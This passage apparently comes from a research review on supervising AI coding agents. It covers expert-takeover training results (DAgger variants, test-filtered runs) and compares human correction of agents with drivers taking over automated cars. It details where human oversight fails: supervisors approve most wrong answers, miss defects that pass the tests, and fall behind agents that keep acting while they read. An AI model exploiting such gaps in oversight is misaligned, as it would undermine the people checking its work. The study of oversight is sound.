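3. Software runs the project's tests and discards every run that fails them. It also discards runs with long repetitive loops.
4. The student trains on the expert's part of the remaining runs.

In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. The table shows how many of the 500 problems on a standard test the larger of two students solved after different kinds of training.

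| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 2,000 complete expert runs and 961 expert continuations | 40.0% |
| The same, including the student's own steps | 31.8% |

Replacing about a third of the complete runs with continuations improved the result, as DAgger's theory suggests. The last row is relevant to methods that treat a supervisor's inaction as approval. Although every run in the data ended with the bug fixed, copying what the student did before the takeover removed almost all of the gain. For the smaller student, copying those actions made no difference.

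Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late takeovers. Students solved 31.0% of the problems when the expert took over in the first few turns and 32.6% when it took over after turn 15. The difference is eight problems, too few to show that later takeovers are better.

The tests checked whether a whole continuation worked, not whether each action was right. In the first batch for the larger student, 62.3% of the runs passed, and only those entered the training data. Engineers could filter human continuations in the same way. This would remove many bad corrections, but not defects that pass the tests, like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

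*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* had a stronger model label every state its student reached. It used the variant in which control switches at random between expert and student, with the choice made once per turn. This switching disturbs a person who is steering, but not a language model. A student trained this way solved 27.3% of the same 500 problems, 3.9 percentage points more than one trained with the best alternative tested. The training gave all labels equal weight, and the results measure the student's success, not the accuracy of the labels.

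People would struggle to supply that many labels. If each label took one minute and each run had 30 turns, labelling one run for each of the 2,338 training tasks would take about 1,170 hours.

Lauffer and colleagues suggest that their method could also use human experts, but their results don't show how well that would work. When the stronger model takes over, it receives the student's whole transcript, rewritten as if the stronger model had produced it. It can act on this immediately, whereas a person who took over after 29 turns of failed searching would first have to read them.

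### Where the comparison with driving fails

Takeover time matters much less when the software stores every state. A programmer who notices a mistake 40 turns later can go back to the turn where it began, if they can find it, and supply the right action there, whereas a driver who responds late leaves the start of the problem without a label. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked for a way to return to a faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there.

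The time a person needs to understand the situation probably matters more here than in a car, but no study appears to have measured it for an agent's half-finished work. The four minutes in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study were for finished answers. The times in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment cover whole tasks, including repairs. Huq and colleagues' participants spent about 15 seconds per step, but this includes both understanding and acting, and many had been watching the agent.

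Researchers could fill this gap by adapting Lu and colleagues' traffic-clip experiment. They could stop an agent at a random turn, give people one, five or twenty minutes with the transcript, and then ask what the agent has done, what is wrong and what the agent should do next. Unlike most driving experiments, this would measure the quality of the correction directly, because software could carry out each proposed action and test the result.

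Some errors people make when correcting cars and robots have no obvious counterpart here. A programmer who takes over doesn't need half a minute to steady the controls, and typing a correction late doesn't make it more abrupt. Overcorrecting would more likely mean rejecting good work, which seems to be rare. By the same calculation as before, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study rejected 2 of 48 correct answers and accepted 22 of 48 wrong ones. Because these errors lean so heavily towards approval, collecting more verdicts would not average them out.

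Like the Swedish drivers, the programmers failed to act on evidence they could see. The drivers saw the problem but expected the car to deal with it. In five of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the programmers produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant, even though they had more time than the drivers. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use a computer, in which the method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they could correct them.

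Supervisors also face time pressure again when an agent keeps working while they read. If checking takes four minutes and the agent acts every ten seconds, it will have taken another 24 actions by the time the supervisor finds a mistake, and some of those actions may depend on the mistake. Pausing the agent prevents this, but the work then stops until the supervisor has finished reading.
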